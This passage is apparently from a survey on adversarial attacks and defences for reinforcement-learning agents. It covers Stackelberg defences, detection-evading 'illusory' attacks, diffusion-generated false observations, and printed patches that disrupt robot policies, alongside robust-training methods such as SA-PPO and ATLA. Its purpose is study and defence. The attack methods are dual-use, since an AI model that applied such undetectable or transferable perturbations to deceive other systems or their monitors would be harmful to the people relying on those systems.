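Where perturbations can change the right action, the designer needs another definition of "best". McMahan and colleagues treat the choice of a defence as a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The agent, as leader, commits to a policy π. The attacker sees the policy and responds with the attack ν that suits it best. If the attacker only wants to minimise the agent's return, the best defence is the policy that achieves

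max min V(μ; π, ν)

where the maximum runs over policies, the minimum runs over attacks, and V(μ; π, ν) is the expected return when the starting state follows the distribution μ. In the three-state example with a start in S1, the best memoryless defence is the policy that stays with a probability of about 0.9.

McMahan and colleagues give two reasons not to prepare for a single known attack. A different attacker may use another method, and the attacker may lie about its method to lure the agent into a weak policy. In the guessing game, an adversary could announce that it always lies, wait for the agent to start inverting its reports, and then tell the truth. A policy that is optimal in the leader-follower game guarantees its value against every attack in the feasible set.

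Both sides generally need memory to play this game optimally. An agent with memory can detect and exploit patterns in the adversary's false observations, so it may earn more than any memoryless agent. McMahan and colleagues showed that when the attacker only wants to harm the agent, the best defence is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. Kaplowitz and colleagues have since developed the first algorithm for finding approximate equilibria in SA-MDPs when policies may depend on history. In an approximate equilibrium, neither side can gain more than a small, fixed amount by changing its own policy alone.

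Computing the best defence is much harder than computing the best attack, which takes only polynomial time in a known environment. McMahan and colleagues showed that the defence problem is NP-hard when observation attacks are possible, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains NP-hard if only an approximate solution is required, or if the agent and attacker are both limited to memoryless policies. The proof uses the fact that even against a fixed attack, the agent has to solve a POMDP, and finding near-optimal policies for POMDPs is NP-hard.

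Without observation attacks, the problem becomes easy again. Suppose the attacker can only replace the agent's actions, the agent sees the true state, and the episode has a fixed number of steps. The agent can then work backwards from the last step, using

V_h(s) = max min [r(s, a†) + E V_{h+1}(s′)]

Here V_h(s) is the value of state s at step h, the maximum runs over the agent's actions a, and the minimum runs over the actions a† that the attacker can substitute for a. The agent can solve this for each state separately, but not under an observation attack, because its response to an observation applies in every state that the attacker can disguise as that observation. In the three-state example, a choice that is right for S1 also determines what the agent does in S2 and S3.

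NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and some defences are simple. In McMahan and colleagues' lava grid, their defence algorithm found a path passing between the two regions where the attacker could act, and the agent kept its full return of 3 under the strongest attack.

### Agents that keep track of the possible states

In larger problems, agents have to use approximate defences. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, adapted beliefs to an unknown adversary. Updating an ordinary belief requires knowing how the observations arise. Sun and Zheng's agent keeps only a set M of states that are still possible, so it needs to know only the limit ε and how the environment works. It updates M in three steps.

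1. At the start, M contains every state within ε of the first observation.
2. After each action, the agent replaces M with all the states that the action could have led to from a state in M.
3. After the next observation, it removes every state that is more than ε away from that observation.

Suppose an agent in a corridor receives positions that may be wrong by one square. It sees "5", so it must be in square 4, 5 or 6. It moves right and must now be in 5, 6 or 7. If the attacker then reports "4", the agent must be in 3, 4 or 5. Only square 5 fits both reports, so the agent now knows exactly where it is. The agent would have learned nothing new from a report of "6". An attacker therefore has to keep its lies consistent over time, which leaves it fewer useful ones.

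The agent then chooses its action pessimistically, as the a that achieves

max min Q(s, a)

where the maximum runs over actions and the minimum over the states s in M. A smaller set makes this rule less cautious. The rule always picks a single action, so it can't reproduce the randomised policies that do well in the three-state example.

Sun and Zheng define a perfect defence as one that is best from every starting state, which may not exist, so their method aims for an approximation. Even in a simplified version of the algorithm, the estimates of Q need not settle down. They proved that if the rewards and transition probabilities change gradually from state to state, the eventual loss compared with the unattacked optimum is at most

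(1 + γ)Δ / (1 − γ)²

where Δ is proportional to ε and also grows with the number of states. The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of Δ is 19,900, while an agent that earns at most 1 per step can't earn more than 100 in total.

The experimental results were much better than the bound suggests. Finding the exact set of possible states requires too much computation in large environments, so Sun and Zheng used two substitutes. They used a recurrent network to predict a set of likely states from past observations and actions in a grid with continuous positions, where the agent looks for gold and has to avoid a bomb. For Atari games, they used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. They trained it on unattacked frames, and it turned each attacked frame into several plausible clean ones.

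The table gives average scores over ten episodes. The grid results are for a critic-based attack with ε = 0.5, and the Pong results are for the PA-AD attack with ε = 15/255. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN are earlier defences that train the agent to act the same way on similar observations.

| Agent | Grid | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −53 | −21 |
| SA-DQN | −100 | −20 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −21 |
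| Pessimistic choice only | −71 | −21 |
| State prediction or image cleaning only | 46 | 18.8 |
| Both | 176 | 19.3 |

On the grid, the combination did far better than either part alone. This test probably understates the value of pessimism, because the pessimistic agent had trained with good predictions, but in the test it received random states near the observation instead. In Pong, almost all of the benefit came from image cleaning.

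The two tasks differ in a way that matters to Li and colleagues' premise. In the grid, a false position is usually a valid position that calls for a different move. Sun and Zheng suggest that the earlier defences failed there for this reason, since acting the same way on similar observations is then a mistake. In Pong, adding a faint pattern to the screen almost never produces an image the game could show. The right action stays the same, and a model of what real frames look like can remove much of the pattern.

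These results don't show how well the agents would perform against an attacker who targets their beliefs, for example with small, consistent errors in the observations that gradually lead an agent to rule out its true state. An agent can make this mistake if a network predicts the set of possible states, but not if the set is computed exactly. Sun and Zheng describe designing such an attacker as an open problem. Their method also needs an unattacked environment for training, and the diffusion model slows the agent down.

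### How much error a given policy can tolerate

A designer who can't compute the best policy can still check whether a given policy is good enough. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) starts with a finished policy, a model of the sensor and the lowest return the designer would accept. It then looks for the largest deviation δ from the sensor model at which the policy is still certain to earn at least that return. For example, if the model gives a 90% chance of a correct reading and δ is 0.05, the true chance may be as low as 85%.

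This kind of error lies between ordinary noise and the attacks in an SA-MDP, because the observations remain random but their probabilities are the worst that δ allows. Kraske and colleagues have in mind cameras that lose calibration and sensors that wear out. One of their examples is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system whose policy was designed with an approximate sensor model.

A larger δ allows more possibilities in the worst case, so the guaranteed return never rises as δ grows. The search can therefore use bisection, which tests the midpoint of the range of δ, keeps the half that must contain the answer, and repeats. Ten rounds narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

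Kraske and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation. A "sticky" deviation depends only on the state and action, like a permanent fault in a sensor. A "non-sticky" one can also depend on the history, like the choices of an attacker who watches the agent. The non-sticky case is more dangerous but easier to compute. If the policy is a finite-state controller, like the one with eight memory states in the grid, the only part of the history that the worst deviation needs to depend on is the controller's current memory state, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. For sticky deviations, it may take exponential time, because the same sensor error has to apply whenever the agent returns to a state, whatever is in its memory, so the algorithm can't choose the worst error for each situation separately. Kraske and colleagues applied their algorithms to problems with tens of thousands of states,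 using approximate calculations of the return.

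## What counts as a small perturbation when the agent sees a sequence?

A small perturbation should leave the right action unchanged and give the agent no reason to suspect an attack. The usual limit on pixel changes guarantees neither. It can allow changes that make a different action correct and rule out changes that don't, and it doesn't require successive observations to be consistent with each other.

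### What the norm limit stands for

Nobody can write a formula for whether an altered picture still shows a panda, so attacks on image classifiers use a limit ε on the change to each pixel instead. If no pixel changes by more than 0.01, a person still sees a panda, so the correct label does not change and any other label is a mistake.

A small perturbation should not change the right action for an agent, just as it should not change the right label for a classifier. The intrinsic neighbourhood B*(s) of Li and colleagues contains only observations that meet this condition, but finding it requires Q*, which the agent is still trying to learn. Most researchers therefore take B(s) to be a norm ball, which contains all observations within ε of the true one.

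This can be a poor substitute because it may understate or overstate how much a change matters. A 20-centimetre position error matters a great deal when a car is passing 10 centimetres from a wall, but hardly at all in an empty car park. In images, the right action may depend on a few pixels. The table compares three changes to one 84 × 84 frame of Pong, assuming that the ball covers four pixels and contrasts fully with the background.

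| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ₂ size | ℓ₁ size | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern of ±0.01 over the whole frame | 0.01 | 0.84 | 71 | Same |
| Whole frame brighter by 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.4 | 706 | Same |
| Ball moved to another place | 1 | 2.8 | 8 | May differ |

The only change that matters is the smallest of the three under ℓ₁, and under ℓ₂ it is smaller than a harmless change in brightness. The ℓ∞ norm works for this example but fails on others. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel completely changes the pixels at the edges of the ball and paddles, yet the ball stays in the same place relative to the paddles.

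A single ε also means something different for each number when a robot's observation mixes joint angles in radians with speeds in metres per second. Rewriting a position in centimetres instead of metres makes the same ε a hundred times stricter. Researchers therefore normalise the numbers first, but the limit then depends on how they do it. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) divides observations by their largest absolute value. If a speed is normally about 0.5 but once reaches 10 during a fall, a limit of 0.05 on the normalised scale allows an error of 0.5, as large as the usual speed. Dividing by the standard deviation is less sensitive to such extremes, but it still ignores how precise each number must be for the task.

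### Checking observations against each other

Unlike a classifier of separate images, an agent can check whether each observation follows from the previous one, the agent's action and the dynamics of the environment. If an attacker shifts the ball in Pong two pixels up in one frame and two pixels down in the next, each frame could come from a real game, but together they show the ball zigzagging in a way the game never produces.

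A simple detector predicts each observation from the previous one and measures the error e. Single errors may be too small to stand out from noise, so a common method called CUSUM adds them up:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − k)

The constant k allows for normal errors, and the detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. With k = 1.5 and a threshold of 3, errors of 1 never cause an alarm. Errors of 2 add 0.5 to S at each step, so S passes the threshold at the seventh.

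An attacker can avoid zigzags by keeping the perturbation steady. *TCRL* (2026) builds this into the attack by limiting how much the perturbation can change between successive steps. The limit grows after each step in proportion to the size of the previous perturbation, so it only loosens. It still doesn't take the world's dynamics into account. A constant five-metre error in the car's reported position satisfies the limit, and the car's reported movements look normal.

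### Attacks that no statistical test can find

Franzmeyer and colleagues replace the limit on size with a limit on detectability. Let τ be the sequence of observations and actions that the agent experiences in an episode, ρ(τ) its probability without an attack and ρ_ν(τ) its probability under the attack ν. An illusory attack minimises the agent's return subject to

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) = E[log(ρ(τ) / ρ_ν(τ))] ≤ κ

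where the expectation is over unattacked episodes. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily an observer could tell the two distributions apart. If it is zero, the distributions are identical and no test does better than guessing, however many episodes the agent collects. Franzmeyer and colleagues call such an attack perfect.

Their smallest example has one step and two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent sees the state and picks one of two actions, for an expected return of 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the return to 0, but the agent then sees the rarer state two thirds of the time and can notice this over many episodes. A perfect attacker always lies in the rarer state and lies half the time in the other. The agent still sees the rarer state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, exactly as it should, and its expected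 return is 1/6. (These returns follow if the right action earns 2 in the rarer state and 0.5 in the other, and a wrong action earns nothing.)

The attack works because the starting state is random. If every episode began in the same state and every action had a deterministic outcome, the agent's actions would determine what it should observe, and a perfectly undetectable attacker could show it only the true observations.

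In longer tasks, the perfect attack shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting state, then simulates how that false state would change in response to the agent's actions. For example, an agent balancing a pole on a cart sees the pole leaning right when it is leaning left, so the corrections that steady the simulated pole topple the real one.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested both kinds of illusory attack and the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues on PPO agents. The agents had a detector trained on unattacked episodes and set to raise a false alarm in 3% of them. The table gives the average return and, in brackets, the share of episodes that the detector flagged. The learned adversary and the ordinary illusory attack had a size limit of 0.2 per step, while the perfect attack had a much looser limit.

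| Task | No attack | Learned adversary | Illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

Hiding the attack barely reduced its damage in CartPole but greatly reduced it in Hopper, where the perfect attack removed less than a third of the agent's return. Keeping perturbations within a small limit of 0.05 did not hide the learned adversary, which the detector still flagged in 76% to 100% of episodes.

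Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed short clips of CartPole and Pendulum to ten graduate students, who had first watched a video of each system without an attack. The students judged the system to be different in 34% of unattacked clips, 32% of clips with an illusory attack and 81% of clips with the learned adversary. With ten people and CartPole clips of only ten frames, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the unattacked clips and those with an illusory attack. But the 81% figure suggests that people notice broken dynamics even when they know nothing about attacks.

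The attacker had considerable advantages in these experiments. It knew the environment's transition probabilities. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tuned the ordinary illusory attack to the detector's sensitivity in each task, so a better detector might catch it. They assumed that the agent sees no true rewards during the attack. An agent that does see them can also use them to check for an attack, as in the three-state example.

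### Natural changes to the picture

Rotating or blurring a camera image can produce a large change by any norm while leaving the scene recognisable. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applied such changes to Atari games without using any information about the agent. In JamesBond, shifting the picture by one pixel cut an ordinary agent's score to 70, while an optimised attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the agent's action, left it at 285. The shifted picture was also closer to the original on LPIPS, a neural-network measure designed to match human judgements of similarity, with a difference of 0.07 compared with 0.26 for the optimised attack.

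Korkmaz then tested two kinds of agent trained to withstand norm-bounded perturbations, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. On a damage scale from 0 to 1, all six changes tested in Pong scored at least 0.8 against every agent, with or without this robust training. In one brightness-only test, adding between 3.1 and 20 grey levels to every pixel made the robustly trained agent's performance collapse but hardly affected the ordinary agent. A change of 3.1 levels out of 255 is small by the ℓ∞ norm, though it may have exceeded the limit used in training.

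Korkmaz concludes that robust training makes agents more fragile than ordinary training does, but the evidence is mixed. Most of the damage figures are too close to 1 to show which agent is more fragile, and in BankHeist, blurring did almost no harm to SA-DDQN (0.003) but severe harm to the ordinary agent (0.98). Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, later repeated four of the changes on an ordinary DQN, SA-DQN and DMBP, a defence that uses a diffusion model and recent frames to reconstruct the true picture. Without an attack, the ordinary agent scored 21 in Pong and 34 in Freeway.

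| Change | Pong: ordinary | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: DMBP | Freeway: ordinary | Freeway: SA-DQN | Freeway: DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33 |
| Rotation by 1° | −20 | −18 | 15 | 27 | 21 | 28 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 18 | 26 | 24 | 27 |

SA-DQN did better than the ordinary agent in five of the eight comparisons and worse in two. So robustness to norm-bounded attacks carries over poorly to natural changes, but it doesn't consistently make agents worse at handling them. DMBP undid most of the damage, which makes sense because the relative positions of the ball, paddles and cars could still be recovered.

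### Changes of meaning

Sun and colleagues argue that diffusion-based defences look strong only because earlier attacks rarely change what a picture means. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to produce a realistic picture of a different situation. In effect, they replace the norm ball around the true state with the set of pictures close to some state the environment can produce.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true recent history and alters a detail, such as by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I continues the false history that the agent has already seen, so the observations might show that the car has passed the crossing when the crossing is still ahead. The table gives average scores over ten runs with an attack at every step. AirSim is a driving simulator, CAR-DQN is the agent that Li and colleagues trained to reduce its largest error, and DP-DQN is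 Sun and Zheng's combination of image cleaning and pessimistic choice.

| Agent | Pong: SHIFT-O | Pong: SHIFT-I | Freeway: SHIFT-O | Freeway: SHIFT-I | AirSim: SHIFT-O | AirSim: SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN (no attack: 21, 34 and 40) | −21 | −21 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| SA-DQN | −21 | −21 | 19 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21 | −21 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| CAR-DQN | −21 | −21 | 10 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
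| DP-DQN | −21 | −21 | 22 | 11 | 19 | 5 |
| DMBP | −14 | −21 | 22 | 19 | 21 | 6 |

DP-DQN's defeat in Pong is the most striking result, since it had scored 19.3 there against the PA-AD attack. CAR-DQN's failure is understandable, because its theory assumes that perturbations never change the right action. In Freeway, however, DMBP kept about two thirds of the normal score under SHIFT-O, and 31 of 34 points when SHIFT-O attacked only a quarter of the steps.

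SHIFT-O's pictures were also very close to the true ones, scoring 0.999 in Freeway on SSIM, a similarity measure where 1 means identical. Norm-bounded attacks with ε = 15/255 scored between 0.59 and 0.75 and did much less damage to DP-DQN. A measure designed to match human perception therefore has the same weakness as a norm, because a car that determines whether it is safe to cross takes up very little of the picture.

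Two automatic detectors flagged every norm-bounded attack at 15/255 but neither version of SHIFT. They measured only how much each frame differed from the previous one, not whether the agent's actions had their expected effects. They also missed the one-degree rotation, presumably because rotating every frame by the same angle leaves the motion smooth. Sun and colleagues accept that a detector built with more knowledge of the environment might flag objects that suddenly disappear under SHIFT-O. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but its frames drift away from the real ones, so a single true frame can reveal the attack.

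They describe this as a trilemma because existing attacks achieve at most two of three aims: changing the meaning, fitting the observed history and staying close to the true state. They leave open whether a better attack could achieve all three. SHIFT also needs the true state and the agent's action-values, and it takes about 0.2 seconds per picture, roughly twelve times as long as an attacker has for each frame of Pong.

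### A pattern printed on the table

SHIFT alters the image after the camera has recorded it. A physical patch, like those Ye and colleagues printed, sits in front of the camera. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) placed a square patch 25 centimetres wide on the tabletop in a robot simulator. They optimised it on FastWAM, a robot model that also learns to predict how the scene will change, and then tested it on four other models without changing it. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with each figure based on 400 episodes.

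| Model | No patch | Random patch under the object | Optimised patch under the object | Optimised patch at the table's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 96 | 62 | 33 | 78 |
| LaWAM | 99 | 92 | 37 | 81 |
| Cosmos Policy | 99 | 86 | 39 | 75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96 | 88 | 50 | 78 |
| π₀ | 93 | 76 | 26 | 51 |

A norm limit on pixels leaves out most of what matters for a patch. The attacker may choose any colours inside it, so the largest pixel change has no useful limit. But the attacker can't adjust the patch from frame to frame, and its appearance changes with the camera angle and whatever covers it. The last two columns show that the same printed square did far more harm under the object the robot had to handle than elsewhere.

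Location also determined which part of the task failed. When Liu and colleagues moved the patch under the second object in two-object tasks, only 7 of 300 episodes succeeded. In 90% of the failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. They report that printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but all the percentages above come from simulation.

The patch is physically on the table, so the camera's observations are accurate, as they are with the adversarial blocker of Gleave and colleagues. The attacker needs no access to the camera's data, which makes the patch a more realistic threat than many perturbations that are far smaller by any norm.

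### Whether to keep norm limits

Norm limits make attacks comparable. Li and colleagues could rank six attacks on the same robot because all six had the same ε. The comparison doesn't extend across tasks, since they used 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for Ant. Neither value measures how large an error a real sensor would make.

Norm limits also make proofs possible. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) recounts that Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on the loss under attack that depends on how consistently the policy acts across B(s). For a norm ball, software can calculate limits on a network's outputs. The alternatives are much harder to compute. Sun and colleagues can't compute the set of states that an environment can produce, so they judge realism by how well a second network reconstructs a picture. Franzmeyer and colleagues have to estimate their divergence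 from samples.

The argument for replacing norm limits is that they make agents look safer than they are. Defences that had withstood norm-bounded attacks failed against SHIFT, and Korkmaz's agents failed after a slight change in brightness. An agent can pass every test within a norm ball and still fail because of a patch that any visitor could put on the table.

Both kinds of test are worth keeping because they measure different things. If a faint pattern makes an agent miss the ball, the agent is at fault, because the right move is still clear from the picture. Such a test therefore gives strong evidence of a weakness when the agent fails, but only weak evidence of safety when it passes. The wider tests should match the threat: a range in physical units for a faulty sensor, area and position for a patch, and consistency over time for an attacker who controls the camera feed.

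A wider B(s) isn't always better for training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that attacks that are too strong can make a task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while attacks that are too weak teach it little robustness. If an attacker can erase a pedestrian from a camera's images without a trace, an agent with only that camera can't know when to brake. Training can at best teach it to drive as if someone might always be there. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the sensors and their connections as well as improving the agent.

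## Which training methods make agents more robust?

Agents withstand attacks better when training penalises them for acting differently on similar observations, and often better still when they also train against an adversary that learns alongside them. Simply training on attacked inputs, the usual defence for image classifiers, has worked much less well. All these methods can lower an agent's return when there is no attack, though recent versions have reduced this loss considerably.

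### Why the remedy for classifiers fails

To make a classifier robust, developers use adversarial training, in which they attack its training images, keep the correct labels and train on the result. An attacked picture of a panda still has the label "panda", so the network can learn from every attack. The obvious equivalent for agents is to attack their observations during training and leave the learning algorithm unchanged.

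In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO under attack on Hopper, the one-legged robot. Attacking half of the training steps cut the agent's return without an attack from 3,168 to 174, and its return under the strongest of five attacks from 734 to 42. Attacking every step cut the return without an attack to 6. They also tested a DQN that had trained on Pong with half of its frames under attack. It scored 10 points instead of 21 when tested without an attack, and still lost 0–21 when attacked.

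An agent learns which actions are good from the rewards that follow them, so its mistakes change the data it learns from. Suppose a walker must take 100 correct steps along a cliff to earn any reward, and attacks during training make it err on 5% of steps. It then earns a reward in only 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of episodes. A classifier with the same error rate still has a correct label to learn from for every image. Hopper is like the cliff walk in that an episode ends when the robot falls, so an agent that keeps falling collects little data about hopping. Attacks can also make good actions look bad. If the robot hops correctly and an attack on the next step makes it fall, the algorithm may lower the probability of the correct hop too.

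The attack in the PPO experiments was also weak. It looked for the false observation with the lowest V, which may be harmless, as the corridor example showed. The agents therefore got little practice against serious attacks, even though they lost much of their training data.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested Hopper agents trained against a critic-based attack. The agents earned a return of 2,755 without an attack but only 291 under the strongest attack, less than half of what an ordinary PPO agent earned under attack (636).

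### A bound on the damage

An attacker who can't change the agent's actions can't do any harm. Zhang and colleagues made this precise with the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

D(s, o) = ½ Σ |π(a | s) − π(a | o)|

The sum runs over the actions a. If the agent goes up with probability 0.7 when it sees the true state s and 0.6 when it sees the false observation o, and otherwise goes down, then D = 0.1. With V(s) for the natural value and W(s) for the value under the worst attack, they proved that

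max [V(s) − W(s)] ≤ α max D(s, o)

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max and R_max is the largest reward in absolute terms. The maximum on the left runs over all states, and the one on the right runs over all states s and all false observations o in B(s).

With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 R_max. Returns can only lie between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200 R_max, and the bound exceeds this once D passes about 0.01. The bound also depends on the worst state in the environment. A DQN always takes its preferred action, so D is 1 if a false observation can change that action in even one state, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Otherwise D is 0 and the bound guarantees that the agent loses nothing.

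The constant is large at least partly because small attacks can do a lot of damage. It grows with 1/(1 − γ)², roughly because an attacker has about 1/(1 − γ) steps on which to cause a mistake, and each mistake can lose the agent about 1/(1 − γ) steps of reward. For example, with γ = 0.99, an agent that walks along an endless cliff and earns 1 per step until it falls has a value of 100 when it is not attacked. An attack that makes it walk off the edge with probability 0.01 at each step reduces its value to about 50, although D is only 0.01.

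Most tasks are less severe than the worst case covered by the bound, so a policy with a larger D may still do well under attack. The bound is a good reason to keep D small during training, but it rarely certifies that the trained agent is robust.

### Penalties for PPO and DQN

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the ordinary training objective. Their version for PPO, called SA-PPO, penalises each visited state s by

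max ½ (μ(o) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(o) − μ(s))

where the maximum runs over o in B(s), μ is the policy's average action and Σ is the covariance of its random noise. Apart from the factor ½, this is the quantity that the MAD attack maximises. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions, which is easier to compute than D and limits it, since D is at most the square root of half the divergence. For a single action, moving the average by δ standard deviations gives a D of at most δ/2. To keep D below 0.01 in this way, training would have to stop the attacker from moving the average by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

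The penalty requires a search for the worst o at every visited state. Zhang and colleagues did this either by gradient steps with added noise, which may miss the worst case, or by convex relaxation. Convex relaxation replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler bounds, which gives an upper limit on the true maximum. Lowering that limit also restricts the true maximum.

For DQN, the penalty concerns the gap between action-values. If a* is the preferred action in the true state, SA-DQN adds

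max { max [Q(o, a) − Q(o, a*)], −c }

where the inner maximum runs over the false observations o in B(s) and all actions a other than a*. The difference is negative as long as a* keeps the highest value on every allowed observation. The small constant c sets the margin at which the penalty stops falling, so the network gains nothing by separating the values further.

The table gives the natural return, followed by the lowest return under attack. The robots faced five attacks, and the Atari agents faced a ten-step gradient attack with ε = 1/255.

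| Task | Ordinary training | Half of training under attack | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (PPO) | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d (PPO) | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| Pong (DQN) | 21 / −21 | 10 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway (DQN) | 34 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist (DQN) | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

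The penalty helped in every task, and on Humanoid it raised the return by a quarter even without an attack. Humanoid has 376 numbers in its observation and is hard to train, so a smoother policy may be easier to learn there. In Pong, SA-DQN was robust only to very small perturbations. It lost by 20 points at ε = 15/255 in later tests by Sun and Zheng.

A stronger penalty doesn't always make an agent more robust. Zhang and colleagues (2021) gradually raised the penalty's weight on Hopper. At the highest weight, the natural return fell to 1,436, and no weight gave a return under attack as high as that of the agents they had trained against a learned adversary.

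### Training against a learned adversary

A smoothness penalty corrects networks that overreact to tiny changes in their input. It doesn't help when the policy itself is risky, as in the small grid with traps. There, the penalty would make the agent act alike on neighbouring squares, which often require different moves. The agent needs a different route, and it has to train against an attacker to find one.

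For this purpose Zhang and colleagues developed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). Each round has two halves.

1. The adversary stays fixed while the agent plays a batch of episodes on false observations. PPO then updates the agent to earn more reward.
2. The agent stays fixed while the adversary plays a batch. PPO then updates the adversary to reduce the agent's reward.

In the first half, the agent has to learn from the false observations it acted on. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they gave the learning algorithm the true states instead.

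When the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a POMDP, so Zhang and colleagues also gave some agents a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network that carries information from step to step, and trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps. They trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives each reported agent's natural return and its lowest return under six kinds of attack, including hundreds of separately tuned adversaries.

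| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
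| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory did little for agents that had never trained under attack, and it lowered their return under attack on HalfCheetah. For agents trained with ATLA, however, memory raised the return under attack on all four robots. An agent has to learn how false observations differ from true ones before its memory can help correct them.

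The combination in the last row had the highest attacked return on every robot, most clearly on Ant. Ant's large observation gives the network more inputs to overreact to and makes the adversary's search harder. ATLA exposes the agent only to the perturbations that its adversary has learned so far, whereas computing the penalty involves searching for any allowed perturbation that changes the action in the states the agent visits. On Walker2d, whose observation has only 17 numbers, adding the penalty to ATLA with memory made almost no difference.

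Alternating training is not guaranteed to settle on a good policy. In the earlier guessing game, for example, the agent could switch endlessly between trusting the reports and inverting them as the adversary adapts, and never learn to toss a coin. The method also needs twice as many environment steps, and its settings vary widely between tasks. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library that includes ATLA with the penalty, uses a penalty weight of 0.3 for Hopper and 0.03 for HalfCheetah. Its learning rate for the adversary's policy is about 33 times higher on Hopper than on Walker2d.

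### The cost in natural return

In the table above, SA-PPO cut HalfCheetah's natural return by about half, and ATLA without memory lowered the natural return of every robot. Li and colleagues studied this loss in 2025 by training PPO agents against the strongest adversary they could compute. They compared these agents with ordinary PPO, SA-PPO and their new method, BAR-PPO. Each entry gives the natural return and the lowest return under six attacks. For SA-PPO, these are the returns of the median agent out of 17.

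| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Strongest adversary | SA-PPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary reduced the natural return by between a third and nearly three quarters. On Ant, the resulting agent lost only 4% of its return under attack, making it by far the most robust by Li and colleagues' relative measure. But the SA-PPO agent had a higher return both with and without an attack. Relative loss means little without the returns themselves, because a robot that never moves would lose nothing under attack.

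In an intrinsic SA-MDP, where one policy is best both with and without an attack, this drop in performance must come from the way agents learn. PPO and similar methods improve a policy in small steps that raise its return, and they stop at a stationary point, where no small step helps. Li and colleagues proved that training against the strongest adversary approaches such a point, under assumptions about the smoothness of the problem, but the policy reached there may not be the best one.

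Training against the strongest adversary can get stuck at a mediocre policy. Suppose that a policy can change gradually from A through B to C. The natural returns are 2, 3 and 5, but B is fragile, so the returns under the strongest attack are 2, 0 and 5. Ordinary training moves from A to C. Training against the strongest adversary stays at A, because every step towards B lowers the return under attack. Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies in their two-state problem led to a poor stationary point of this kind. Ordinary training can instead stop at a fragile policy with a high natural return, because its objective ignores attacks.

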